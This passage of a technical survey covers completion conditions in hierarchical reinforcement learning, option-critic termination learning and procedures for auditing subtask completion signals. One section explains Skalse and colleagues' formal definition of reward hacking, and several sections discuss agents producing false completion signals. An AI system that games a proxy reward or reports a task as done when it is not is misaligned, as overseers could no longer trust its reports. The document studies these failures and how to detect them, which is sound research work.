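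Adjusting ε can't correct a poor choice of coordinates. *Strict Subgoal Execution* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses ant mazes in which a simulated four-legged robot has an observation of 29 numbers, but its subgoals are positions on a map. The distance rule ignores the robot's posture, so a robot that flipped over near its subgoal would still satisfy it, much as a flipped brick satisfied a test of height. Straight-line distance also ignores walls. If the threshold were 2 metres, a robot 1 metre from its subgoal would count as having arrived even if it were on the wrong side of a thin partition.

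The obvious remedy is to include more coordinates, but this makes success rarer. Bortkiewicz and colleagues point out that when every coordinate has to be within its threshold, the chance of reaching the subgoal is the chance of meeting all these conditions together. If ten coordinates were independent and each was within its threshold 90% of the time, the subgoal would count as reached in only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of attempts. Gürtler and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty. A subgoal that specifies the full state includes things the agent can't control, such as the position of a flying ball, and the upper level would have to predict them all to choose a feasible subgoal. Designers therefore tend to restrict subgoals to the agent's own body, which leaves the state of everything else out of G.

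However, G can use variables that are not part of the subgoal. For example, the upper level could send only a position, while the completion condition checked the position, the robot's posture and which side of the partition it was on. Some failures would then be due to things the lower level could not control, which adds noise to its training, but a completion signal would give more information about the robot's state.

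#### Thresholds that change during training

Bortkiewicz and colleagues propose setting the threshold automatically. Their method stores how far from the subgoal the lower level ended each of its most recent attempts (1,000 in the main experiments). It sets the threshold for each coordinate at a chosen quantile of these distances, so the threshold tightens as the policy improves. With the quantile at 0.1, for example, an attempt has to end about as close as the best tenth of recent ones to meet the threshold.

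With the quantile at 0.1, this raised HAC's success on the drawbridge task from 10.8% to 98.5% at the original starting threshold, but with the quantile at 0.5, success was 2.4%. Over the eight combinations of task and method, the best of the three quantiles Bortkiewicz and colleagues tried was better than the fixed threshold in five, equal to it in two and worse in one. Choosing the best of three after the fact overstates the benefit of using quantiles, and they name the lack of a single quantile that works everywhere as the approach's main limitation.

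An adaptive threshold makes the subtask success rate almost meaningless to an inspector. With one coordinate and a quantile of 0.1, about a tenth of recent attempts pass by construction, however precise the policy is. If the policy gets worse, the threshold loosens. The distances themselves are still informative, so the inspector should plot them or score all attempts against one fixed threshold that isn't used in training.

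### Subgoals with a time attached

Sometimes an agent must reach a subgoal at the right time as well as in the right position. Gürtler and colleagues give the example of returning a tennis ball with a racket. In hierarchical agents, the lower level often receives a reward of −1 for every step before it reaches a subgoal, so it learns to get there as fast as it can. A sequence of racket positions that hits the ball early in training stops working when the lower level gets faster. Each subtask would then seem to be improving, with shorter durations and no loss of accuracy, while the racket began to miss the ball.

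In HiTS, the upper level specifies a subgoal g and a number of steps Δt. The lower level stays in control for exactly Δt steps, even if it reaches g early. It receives a reward of 1 if it is close enough to g at the last step, and 0 otherwise. T therefore depends only on the step count, and G is a distance test that the program applies once, at the last step. A robot that passes through the subgoal but is no longer close to it at the last step has not completed the subtask.

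Gürtler and colleagues report that HiTS learned three new tasks with moving surroundings in which earlier methods found no stable solution. Bortkiewicz and colleagues later complicated this comparison by finding that HAC reached only 10.8% on the drawbridge at its original threshold but 97.5% at a quarter of that threshold. The threshold therefore caused at least some of HAC's trouble on that task. HiTS was above 99% at every threshold.

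Adding a time uses the clock as a substitute for the surroundings, which are still missing from G. This works best if the surroundings change without any influence from the agent. Gürtler and colleagues assume this in their proof that timed subgoals, together with relabelling, give the upper level stable data. They argue that contact between an agent and its surroundings is often brief, as when a racket hits a ball, and that the upper level can learn to set its subgoals around those moments. But even when the assumption holds, the elapsed time determines only how probable each condition of the surroundings is. In a hypothetical variation where a drawbridge sometimes opened late, a ship could be in the right place at the right second, produce a completion signal and hit the bridge. A completion condition that also checked whether the bridge was open would prevent this false signal.

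### Strict conditions and loose ones

Strict Subgoal Execution, Hwang and colleagues' method, enforces completion during training. The upper level chooses a subgoal on a map, a planner finds a path to it through a series of waypoints, and the lower level follows the path. If the agent stops within the threshold distance of the subgoal, the upper level receives the reward collected on the way and the episode continues. If it doesn't, the method stores two records:

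- a failure, in which the chosen subgoal earns nothing and the episode ends at once, so that the upper level forfeits all later reward;
- a partial success, in which the last waypoint reached takes the place of the subgoal and earns the reward collected up to that point.

The second record resembles hindsight relabelling, but the failure remains in the data beside it.

Hwang and colleagues compared two versions of the method with seven others on nine simulated tasks, with five training runs each, and found that both versions did better overall. The difference was greatest in tasks with intermediate objectives. In one of these, the robot has to collect two keys in order and then go to a goal. The trained agent did this with three upper-level decisions, while the other methods largely failed on tasks of this kind. The agent did not learn the two-key task at all when Hwang and colleagues replaced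 strict execution with ordinary hindsight relabelling or removed the failure and partial-success records. The advantage was small on an easier maze with a narrow passage, where Strict Subgoal Execution took 432 episodes to reach a 60% success rate and one of the other methods took 425.

Strictness discourages exploration, because an upper level that loses all its reward after a failure learns to avoid places where it has failed, including places it could reach with more practice. Hwang and colleagues counter this with a separate exploration policy that often picks rarely visited areas, and the agent did worse without it. The planner also avoids places where the agent has often failed. It multiplies the distance to a point on the map by five times the failure rate there, whenever that factor is above 1, so a point with 40% failures seems twice as far away as it is.

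The method enforces G even if G is wrong. If the robot regularly ended up on its back in some place but within the threshold, that place would have a low failure rate, and the planner would send the robot there more often. The experiments measured task success and learning speed. They are good evidence that an upper level learns better when it can rely on its completion signals, but they do not test whether a person would have accepted how the subgoals ended.

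The errors of a strict success condition are easier to find than the false successes of a loose one. They appear in the log as timeouts and failures, and an inspector who replays some of these will notice endings that look good. This is a reason to lean towards strictness in the signal sent to the upper level. The argument is weaker early in training, when a strict condition may give the lower level no successes to learn from. A designer can then use a loose condition or a shaping reward to guide the lower level, and use the strict condition to decide what is reported to the upper level and logged as complete. The log will still show if the agent never passes the strict test.

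### Conditions on the route

None of these rules covers the route. A condition on states sometimes can't distinguish a finished ride from one that never began, as in the example of the taxi whose passenger is already at the destination. The condition needs some memory of what has happened, and a common way to provide it is a *reward machine*, a finite automaton (a device with a fixed number of internal states) that runs alongside the agent. A *labelling function* detects events such as "passenger boards" at each step. The machine changes state according to these events and outputs reward as it does so.

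A machine for the taxi might work as follows. The closed street is an invented addition, to show how a route condition fits in.

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Completion signal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Passenger boards | Aboard | No |
| Aboard | Passenger gets out at the destination | Delivered | Yes |
| Waiting or Aboard | Taxi enters a closed street | Failed | No, and none later |

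If the passenger starts at the destination, the machine is in Waiting and sends no signal, because nobody has boarded yet. If the taxi takes the closed street, no later delivery counts. A hospital robot could have a similar rule for a ward it must not enter.

The policy needs to observe the machine's state, since a taxi in the same square should act differently before and after the ride. Dietterich similarly suggests treating his stack of open subtasks as an additional part of the state. In Hwang and colleagues' two-key task, the robot's observation also includes a flag for each key. The first key earns a reward of 1, the second earns 1 only if the robot has the first, and the goal earns 5 only if it has both.

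A reward machine can enforce only those route conditions that someone has expressed as events, so it does nothing about a vase that nobody thought of. It also depends on the labelling function being right, and its memory makes errors last. Suppose the labelling function wrongly reports whichever event the machine is waiting for in 1% of steps, independently each time. Over 100 steps in which no passenger ever boards:

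- the chance of at least one false "boards" is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%;
- the chance that a false "gets out at the destination" follows it, which produces a completion signal for an imaginary ride, is about 26%.

False reports of the closed street at the same rate would wrongly fail 63% of 100-step rides that avoid it. If the function misses one boarding in ten and one arrival in ten, the machine will miss 19% of real deliveries.

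Requiring an event to appear in two consecutive steps would reduce the 63% to about 1%, but only if the errors are independent. A shadow that triggers a false passenger detection will probably trigger another a moment later. Training can make this worse by reinforcing behaviour that returns the agent to places where a false report earned reward. Another approach is to track a probability for each machine state instead of selecting a single state, and to send the completion signal only when "Delivered" is probable enough. This approach depends on a realistic estimate of how often the labelling function is wrong, and in which situations.

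### What careful specification cannot guarantee

A designer might hope that a sufficiently careful condition, even if it left out some details, would never reward a change for the worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved that this is almost never possible in a certain strict sense. They compare a proxy reward, which the agent is trained on, with the true reward, which the designer cares about. Let J(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

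J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

so that moving from π to π′ looks like an improvement and is really a loss. If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a true reward of 1 for each. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it gives more reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. In a variation on their example, the robot can also act at random. One policy cleans only the attic, for a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom with probability 0.9, for an expected proxy reward of 0.9 and an expected true reward of 1.9. The proxy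 now gives the first policy a higher reward, although its true reward is lower.

The theorem generalises this. If the set of possible policies includes every policy that chooses actions with fixed probabilities in each state, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same expected total. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less, and expected reward is a linear function of these frequencies. Unless one of two linear functions is constant or both increase in exactly the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other. Any set of policies with volume in the space of these frequencies contains policies that differ in this way. The result therefore still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, because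 those sets have volume too.

Potential-based shaping passes the test because it preserves the ranking of policies. A completion condition fails if it differs from the intended outcome in any way that affects that ranking. The theorem applies directly to conditions on states because it assumes finitely many states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. It also covers route conditions if the environment's state includes the reward machine's state.

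The result doesn't apply to finite sets of policies, such as the deterministic policies of a finite environment. If the policies in such a set don't all behave alike, every true reward has some unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent to it nor trivial, though the designer's own proxy may not be one. Even when a proxy is hackable, an agent may not find the bad policy, and the loss may be small. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", and they cite an empirical study by Pan and others in which training on hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

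The definition is also symmetrical, so it covers completion conditions that are too strict. Suppose G accepts only endings that the designer would accept, but misses some of them. No completion signal is then false, but the pair is still hackable, because G ranks a policy that reaches a recognised ending half the time above one that always reaches a good ending that G misses. The theorem therefore does not show that unintended completions are unavoidable. A strict enough condition can exclude them, though it will rank some good policies too low, and to write one the designer has to know the boundary of the intended outcome. Skalse and colleagues recommend treating a learned reward as a means of training a policy in a safe and controlled setting, and validating that policy before deploying it.

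## Agents that learn for themselves when a subtask ends

Some agents learn their termination conditions along with their subtask policies, so no designer writes a rule for stopping or for success. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) presents the best-known method of this kind, *option-critic*, which is designed to work without subgoals or pseudo-rewards. The designer chooses the number of options, and the algorithm adjusts the rest to increase the reward for the whole task. An inspector therefore has no written completion condition to check and must first determine whether the learned terminations are meaningful.

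### Learning to stop from the value of continuing

Suppose the agent is running option o and has just arrived in state s′. Let Q(s′, o) be the total discounted reward it can expect if it continues with o, and V(s′) the total it can expect if it stops and the upper level chooses again. It stops with probability β, so the value of arriving in s′ is

U(o, s′) = (1 − β) Q(s′, o) + β V(s′)

If β rises by a small amount δ, this value changes by δ(V − Q). The difference A(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − V(s′) is the *advantage* of continuing. Raising β therefore helps when A is negative and hurts when it is positive. If θ stands for the parameters that determine β, and α for the learning rate, the update is

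θ ← θ − α (∂β/∂θ) A(s′, o)

A change in β also affects what happens later. Bacon and colleagues show that the full gradient is a sum of terms like this one, each weighted by how often the agent arrives in that state with that option. They describe the result as a gradual version of Sutton and colleagues' rule, in which the agent abandons an option for a better one.

The trouble is that A is never positive if the upper level always picks the best option. V is then the highest of the Q values, so A is zero for the best option and negative for every other, and the update can raise β but never lower it. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Termination Critic* that noise in the estimates alone may make another option look better. Each time this happens, the current option's β rises. When the estimates recover, A returns to zero, which leaves β at its raised value.

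When the upper level sometimes explores, V is slightly lower than the best Q, so the best option has a small positive advantage. In an invented example, two options are worth 10 and 8, and the upper level picks at random one time in ten. V is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 8 = 9.9, so the advantages are +0.1 and −1.9. The push towards stopping the weaker option is 19 times as strong as the push towards continuing the better one, so a brief error in the ranking can undo a long period of correct updates.

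Task reward alone does not discourage an agent from ending its options at every step. Bacon and colleagues note that single actions are enough to behave optimally in any Markov decision process. An agent that stops at every step can also pick the same option again. In the Atari games used in *When Waiting is not an Option*, the stopping probability of uncorrected options quickly rose to 100%. Every option then lasted one step, so a stop did not indicate whether a subtask was finished.

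### Charging for a switch

Bacon and colleagues countered the drift in their Atari experiments by adding 0.01 to the advantage. *When Waiting is not an Option* derives this correction from a *deliberation cost*, a penalty η that the agent receives whenever an option stops, because choosing an option takes more computation than following one. The update uses A + η in place of A, so β rises only if the current option is worse than the alternative by more than η. Longer options spread the penalty over more steps. If an option continues with the same probability κ at every step, its average penalty per step is (1 − γκ)η. With γ = 0.99, this average is about 0.11η for an option that continues 90% of the time and η for one that always stops after a step.

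In Amidar, a game in which the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies, agents trained with the charge kept one option for long stretches and ended it at certain intersections, where they had to choose a direction. Scores also improved, up to a point. The table gives final scores for the version in which the termination update counts only the immediate charge.

| Charge η | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
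|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

A second version also counted future charges, and its scores were erratic. On Asterix it scored 700 with η at 0.01, 8,700 at 0.025 and 2,450 at 0.03. The scores have no error bars, so some of the difference may be variation between training runs, but Harutyunyan and colleagues call the method highly sensitive to η. This is partly because the effect of the charge depends on its size relative to the values of the states, so a setting that suits one game can be far too small in a game with larger rewards.

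A deliberation cost makes options last longer, but it is the same wherever they stop, so long options are poor evidence that an agent has found a subgoal. When Harutyunyan and colleagues trained options with this cost in a four-room grid, the stopping probability tended to settle at 0 everywhere or 1 everywhere.

### Rewarding predictable endings

Harutyunyan and colleagues remove the task reward from the termination condition altogether. In their method, the termination critic, subtask policies still learn from reward, but β learns to make the option's end state predictable. The measure is the entropy of the end states:

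H = −Σ P(x) log P(x)

where P(x) is the share of runs that end in state x, over all the states from which the agent starts the option. An option that always ends in the same doorway has an entropy of 0, and one that ends equally often in each of four doorways has an entropy of 2 bits. The starting states have to be pooled, because otherwise an option could end in a different place for every start and still count as predictable.

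To lower this entropy, the algorithm learns a model that predicts where the option will end from any given state. If the option ends in the current state more often than in the states where the model predicts it would otherwise end, the algorithm raises β. If it ends there less often, the algorithm lowers β. A second term corrects for the state in which the run began. Over many updates, the option comes to end in only a few states.

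The main experiment used a four-room grid, shown to the agent as an image, with a goal that moved among eight locations every 20 episodes. Only the upper level, not the options, could see where the goal was. The learned options mostly stopped in small regions, though not always in a single one. Averaged over a range of settings, the agent learned faster than one with a deliberation cost. Harutyunyan and colleagues also built sets of four options by hand, varying their targets and how concentrated their endings were, and measured the quality of the plans each set allowed after ten rounds of computation. Sets with more predictable endings generally gave better plans. However, even options with random policies and random stopping gave better plans than single actions alone, so better planning does not show that an option does anything sensible.

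A predictable ending also does not show that the option does what anyone wanted. An option that always ends in the same state minimises the entropy, whichever state that is. Harutyunyan and colleagues say that the end state depends on the learning process, which favours states the option already visits often. An option that always left by the wrong hallway would therefore get a perfect score. An option that never stopped might in effect get one too, because the entropy is only meaningful if every run ends. The researchers did not see this happen, but they describe finding a general way to prevent it as an open problem. The method does make inspection easier, since a person can look at a handful of end states instead of hundreds.

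### An agent forced to stop at every step

Option-critic tends to perform better when it has more options. A natural explanation is that following each option for several steps produces longer stretches of purposeful behaviour. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, tested this by training a second agent with β fixed at 1, so that the upper level chooses an option afresh for every action. If the explanation is right, the benefit of extra options should disappear in this agent.

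Liu and Jing's environment was a 13-by-13 grid divided into four rooms, with the goal in the east doorway and 103 other free cells. They used five versions, one without disturbances and four in which the agent sometimes slipped to a neighbouring cell or jumped to a random one. Training lasted 1,000 episodes of at most 1,000 steps, and they repeated it with 350 random seeds, using the same seeds for each agent they compared.

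To compare the agents, they froze each one after training, switched off exploration in its subtask policies, and calculated the expected number of steps to the goal from the known transition probabilities, averaged over all 103 starting cells. (The upper level still made 10% of its choices at random, which the calculation included.) They did not use training curves because random exploratory actions make an agent look worse than it is. The calculation has no sampling error, so the only remaining uncertainty is the variation between training runs. The table gives the results for a reward of −1 per move, averaged over the five versions.

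| Number of options | Expected steps, learned stopping | Expected steps, forced to stop at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 |

Both agents improved about eightfold, and for every number of options, the 95% interval for the difference between them included zero. Each agent's chance of reaching the goal within 1,000 steps rose from about 4% to about 96%.

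Learned stopping did affect performance when the agent received the original reward of 1 for reaching the goal and performance was measured during training. It reduced the number of steps by 12% to 24% with two options, made little difference with four, and increased the number by 11% to 37% with eight. In two versions that used neural networks, the effect had no consistent direction. These results are good evidence that the learned rule does not reliably improve performance, but the paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that it "contributes nothing".

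Liu and Jing attribute the change of sign to how stopping interacts with exploration. If the stopping rule and the upper level use the same value estimates, and V is the highest of them, the fully trained rule stops at every step and is identical to the forced one. If the upper level adds a bonus for options it has rarely tried, while the stopping rule uses the plain estimates, the rule can block that exploration. In their example, a good option gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4, and a bad one always gives 1/2. The agent first tries each option twice. With probability 1/16, the good option gives no reward both times, so its estimate is 0. When the upper level later selects it again, the stopping rule keeps the bad option running because the estimate is 1/2 for continuing and 0 for switching. The agent never collects the data that would correct the mistake, so it continues to receive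 1/4 less reward per step, on average, than the good option would give.

Because of such cases, the expected loss of the learned rule grows linearly with the number of steps, while the loss from always stopping grows only logarithmically. The proof concerns the worst case, and Liu and Jing also give an example in which blocking exploration saves reward because the current option is already the best. The proof also assumes more systematic exploration than the occasional random choices in their grid experiments, so it supports their explanation of those results but does not establish it.

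### Options that are wrong in most states

Liu and Jing looked for an explanation other than persistence for why eight options beat one. They test one option in one state at a time, first working out which actions an optimal policy could take there. With a reward of −1 per move, these are the actions that shorten the walking distance to the goal, and 65 of the 103 cells have two of them. They call the option *necrotic* in that state if its preferred action is not one of these. With the goal-only reward, they instead call it necrotic if it gives the optimal actions a combined probability below 1%.

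The test also shows whether errors come from the options or the upper level. In any state, either every option is wrong, the upper level prefers a wrong option although a right one is available, or the upper level prefers a right option. The next table gives the results for the most disturbed version of the grid, with a reward of −1 per move. The last column, which is not from the paper, shows how often all the options would be wrong if each option's action in every cell were picked at random. It assumes that the 38 cells without two acceptable actions have exactly one.

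| Options | Wrong in a typical option | Wrong in all options | A right option exists, but the upper level prefers a wrong one | Expected steps | Wrong in all options, if picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 59.0% | 0% | 959.5 | 59.2% |
| 2 | 59% | 36.5% | 17.6% | 875.8 | 36.5% |
| 4 | 59% | 15.5% | 32.9% | 509.4 | 15.6% |
| 8 | 59% | 3.9% | 42.7% | 220.5 | 3.9% |

Adding options made it less likely that all of them were wrong in the same place, without making any single option better. Performance improved as that likelihood fell. Liu and Jing compare the effect to the redundancy in an ensemble.

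The results match random choice very closely. On this test, the subtask policies seem to have learned nothing about direction, and the upper level was picking from a set of arbitrary actions that became more varied as the number of options grew. Random choice can also explain why all eight options were wrong in 3.9% of cells. A cell with one acceptable action is harder to get right by chance than a cell with two, and this difference is enough to produce 3.9% with no link between the options. Liu and Jing instead read the figure as a sign that options trained together tend to fail together, because independent failures would give only 1.5% if every cell were equally difficult.

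#### How a policy gets stuck, and what frees it

The policies got stuck because of two settings from the original option-critic experiments. Each subtask policy divides its preferences by a *temperature* of 0.001 before converting them to probabilities, and its learning rate is 0.25, so an advantage is in effect multiplied by 250. If four actions start out equally likely, an advantage of 0.008 for the action just taken raises its probability above 0.7, and an advantage of 0.032 raises it above 0.999. Taking that action again then barely changes the policy, because the update shrinks as the probability approaches 1. Taking a different action could still change the policy, but the agent hardly ever tries one. Since the first advantage estimates are nearly uninformed, the action the policy settles on is close to arbitrary.

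To test this account, Liu and Jing trained agents for 500 episodes, copied them exactly, and continued training in two branches. One branch trained as before. In the other, the subtask policies took a random action 10% of the time. They then evaluated both branches without these random actions and got the following results for the goal-only reward.

| Options | Expected steps, no exploration | Expected steps, exploration in the second half | Seeds that improved |
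|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 306.7 | 55.4 | 350 of 350 |
| 2 | 152.9 | 67.2 | 344 of 350 |
| 4 | 79.1 | 69.3 | 211 of 350 |
| 8 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 138 of 350 |

A single option with exploration did as well as eight without it. With exploration, adding options made performance worse, probably because the same amount of training was spread over more policies. When agents explored from the start under the reward of −1 per move, those with one option needed 36.5 steps and those with eight needed 85.0. Exploration also made single options work in the neural-network versions, one of which used a temperature of 0.5, so the extreme temperature setting is not the whole cause of their failure without exploration.

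Liu and Jing acknowledge that their test requires a list of acceptable actions for each state. They could compute this list for a small grid, but in larger environments an inspector would need a substitute, and any errors in it would carry over to the test. They also acknowledge that the number of options at which redundancy stops helping depends on how the options were trained together. The share of wrong cells can't be read as a failure rate, because the test counts any action that fails to shorten the route as wrong, including a harmless detour. In one representative run, a single option trained with exploration was still wrong in 37 of 103 cells, yet agents of this kind reached the goal 99.9% of the time on average.

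### Learned stopping in a language model

Researchers have recently applied the same methods to language models for a different purpose. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router activates a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). The selection changes at almost every token, which is slow if the experts don't all fit in fast memory. Shen and Henderson (2026), in *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models*, treat a set of permitted experts as an option. They add a controller to each layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open model with 32 experts per layer. The controller decides when to replace the set, and they train it using option-critic with a deliberation cost.

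With 16 experts permitted at a time and η at 0.02, the set of experts changed at about 4% of tokens, down from between 54% and 59%. Accuracy fell from 71.5% to 64.0% on a mathematics benchmark and from 79.5% to 72.5% on a test of general knowledge. Doubling η reduced switching to 1.2% of tokens, and accuracy to 55.0% on mathematics and 63.0% on general knowledge. With only eight experts permitted and η at 0.02, accuracy on mathematics fell much further, to 27.5%. Each result comes from one training run and 200 questions, with a margin of error of about six or seven points.

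These figures show that a penalty for switching can keep learned options long in a large model, but not how much the learned timing matters. The controller started with a switching probability of about 5%, so its options were already long when training began. The methods Shen and Henderson compare it with either remove experts or weights permanently or choose experts at random for every token. A controller that replaced its set of experts at fixed intervals would be a more direct comparison.

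There is also no subgoal here for a stop to complete. The reward measures how closely the model's output matches the original model's, and an expert set ends when another seems sufficiently better. Nothing in the training supports treating a change of set as a signal that a step is finished, even if changes tended to come at the end of a sentence or a step in a proof.

### Checking options that nobody specified

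An inspector can begin by plotting how long each option lasts and β, its probability of stopping, in each state. A mean length near 1 shows collapse, and a length equal to the time limit suggests that β has settled at 0. An option that stops with probability 0.1 in every state lasts ten steps on average, and about 35% of its runs last longer than ten. If the observed lengths follow this kind of distribution and β hardly varies between states, the option is stopping at random. The log should record every stop, including those after which the upper level picks the same option again. If it records only changes of option, a collapsed option that is always picked again will look like a long one.

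The second check is to train a matched agent that ends its subtask at every step, then compare the two agents with learning and exploration turned off. If they perform equally well, the reward for the whole task is not evidence that the learned stops mark useful points. The stops might still do so by accident, or be useful for another task. The comparison needs enough seeds to be informative, but probably fewer than 350 when the effect is large.

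Each option also needs to be judged on its own, because the whole agent can earn a good return even when some options are broken. In the eight-option agents above, the upper level's preferred option was wrong in nearly 47% of states, including those where every option was wrong, yet these agents needed less than a quarter as many steps as those with one option. Where no list of acceptable actions exists, an inspector can run each option alone from a range of states and see whether it makes progress. An option that does poorly across the whole environment may have specialised in one room, so failure in the states where the upper level actually chooses it is stronger evidence of a fault.

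### When the purpose comes afterwards

Bacon and colleagues found that their options were more likely to stop near doorways, which agreed with the intuition that doorways make good subgoals. But nobody had asked for an option that goes to a doorway, so an option that stops in the middle of a room has not failed at anything the designer wanted. The designer intends an outcome only for the task as a whole, and may also set general prohibitions, such as a rule that a hospital robot must keep out of a certain ward. A learned option can break such a rule regardless of its purpose.

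Once somebody names a learned option "go to the doorway" and a planner or supervisor starts to rely on that name, the name works as a completion condition. If the agent then stops in the middle of the room and the system reports "doorway reached", that is an unintended completion in the full sense. The same is true of subtasks that researchers identify inside sequence models, which are also named after training.

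A name chosen by looking at a plot will fit that plot, so the inspector should turn the name into an explicit condition and test it on new runs, preferably from starting states that were not used to choose it. The inspector should also check whether random stopping could explain the same pattern. Every trip between rooms passes through a doorway, so if an agent spends, for example, 30% of its steps near doorways, an option that stops at random will make about 30% of its stops there. The test should therefore compare the probability of stopping per visit near doorways with the same probability elsewhere.

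If the name fails this test, we can't tell from the evidence whether the option or the name is wrong. For an agent that only has to reach the goal, dropping the name does no harm. If a supervisor needs an option that reliably reaches the doorway, someone has to specify that requirement and train for it, which gives the option an ordinary designer-specified completion condition.

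## Testing each subtask policy and its hand-over to the next

Once a subtask has a written completion condition, an inspector can test its policy separately from the rest of the agent. For each run, the inspector compares the completion signal with a verdict from a person or measurement that played no part in training. Good results from the whole agent cannot replace this test, as Liu and Jing's eight-option agents showed.

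### The test procedure

1. Freeze the subtask policy, the upper level, and any threshold or success detector that changes during training. Switch off exploration, unless the agent will also explore in use.
2. Collect starting states from two sources: those used in training, and those that the upper level really produces. To get the second set, run the whole agent and save the state every time it calls the subtask.
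3. Run the policy from each saved state until it stops.
4. Record the end state, the route, the duration, the rule that stopped the run, and whether there was a completion signal.
5. Judge a sample of the runs, with and without a signal, by a measurement that the policy was not trained on.
6. Tabulate the signal against the judgement.
7. Group similar end states and look closely at the rare groups.

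The two sets of starting states can give very different results, as they did for Rui and colleagues' household robot. The second set should include calls from episodes in which the whole task failed, since those episodes contain many of the awkward starting states. This set goes out of date whenever someone retrains an earlier subtask.

The judge can be a person, a hand-written measurement such as finger contact, or a learned model, whose errors also need measuring. People who can see the completion signal may lean towards agreeing with it, so it is better to hide the signal from them. The judge should see the route as well as the end state.

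In the following constructed example, an inspector runs a delivery robot's "reach the stairs" subtask 500 times and judges every run.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion signal | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| No signal | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| Total | 395 | 105 | 500 |

The completion condition misclassified 35 runs, even though the success rate in the log (80%) is close to the judge's (79%). The false completions and missed successes almost cancel out, so comparing only the two rates would hide these errors.

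The 20 false completions are 5% of the 400 signals, the rate that matters to a supervisor or an upper level that relies on "done". They are also 19% of the 105 bad endings, which measures how well the completion condition rejects bad endings. If the policy improved and produced fewer bad endings, the 5% rate would fall without any repair to the condition. A later change in the policy or its surroundings could then bring the false completions back.

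### How much a sample can show

The 5% error rate is an estimate based on 20 errors in 400 signals, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.3% to 7.6%. If the judge had found no errors in 300 signals, the true rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate 300 signals would contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Ruling out a rate above 0.1% in the same way takes about 3,000 signals with no errors.

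These calculations assume that the runs are independent. If the policy and simulator are both deterministic, every run from the same starting state is identical, so 300 runs from ten starting states give only ten observations. The calculations also assume that the judge makes no mistakes. A judge who wrongly rejects 2% of good endings would reject about eight out of 400, so it is worth rechecking every rejection and some acceptances.

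A single error rate can also hide a difference between the two sources of starting states. Suppose 200 of the 400 signals came from training starts and included 4 errors, while the other 200 came from the upper level's own starts and included 16. The error rates are then 2% (interval about 0.8 to 5.0%) and 8% (about 5.0 to 12.6%). In use, the agent will begin subtasks from the second kind of start, so 8% is the better forecast.

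#### Rare groups of end states

Judging a completion usually takes longer than running the policy, so an inspector may have thousands of recorded completions but time to judge only a few hundred. A random sample can miss a rare fault. If 50 of 5,000 completions end in the same odd place, a random sample of 100 has about a 36% chance of including none of them. An inspector who first groups the end states by the agent's position and posture and the positions of nearby objects can sample from every group. The numbers in the next table are again made up.

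| Where the robot stopped | Completions | Judged | Rejected | Estimated false completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the stairs | 4,800 | 200 | 2 | 48 |
| Against the stairwell wall | 150 | 30 | 6 | 30 |
| Edge of a loading dock | 50 | 30 | 27 | 45 |

The estimated rate of false completions is 123 in 5,000, or 2.5%. To get this figure, the inspector has to scale each group's rejections up to the size of the group. Dividing the 35 rejections by the 260 judged runs would give 13%, because the sample contains a far larger share of odd endings than the agent's runs do. The loading dock accounts for only 1% of the completions but more than a third of the estimated errors.

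Grouping helps only if the recorded variables distinguish good endings from bad ones. Harmful routes to a normal end state need their own groups, based on how long the robot took or which places it passed through.

#### Several subtasks in a row

If a task has five subtasks and each one's completion signal is false 5% of the time, the chance that all five are correct is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, provided the errors are independent. They may not be independent, because the subtasks may share a success detector, so that one flaw affects them all. Dim light or a slippery floor may also cause several errors in the same episode, and a subtask that ends badly may leave the next one in a starting state its policy has never encountered.

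If each of five subtasks has a 5% error rate in the full sequence, the chance of no error lies between 75%, when no two errors occur in the same episode, and 95%, when errors always occur together. But if the 5% was measured from clean starting states, a subtask that ends badly can raise the error rates of later subtasks, and the chance of no error may fall below 75%.

### Combining subtask tests into a guarantee

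There is a way to multiply success rates without assuming independence. Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, give each subtask four things besides its policy:

- entry conditions, the set of states from which it may start;
- exit conditions, the set of states it has to reach;
- a time limit;
- a required success probability p, which the policy must meet from every entry state.

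The exit set of each subtask must also lie entirely inside or entirely outside the entry set of every other subtask. Suppose the exit set of "reach the stairs" covered the whole landing, but "go down" could start only from the half nearest the steps. The upper level could not determine from a completion signal whether "go down" was available. The designer would have to narrow the exit set or widen the entry set.

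With this rule in place, the upper level can plan on a small model of the task. In this model, each subtask either succeeds with its own probability p and leads to a known next set of states, or fails and ends the attempt. The main theorem is that the real agent reaches the goal at least as often as the model predicts if every subtask succeeds with probability at least p from every entry state.

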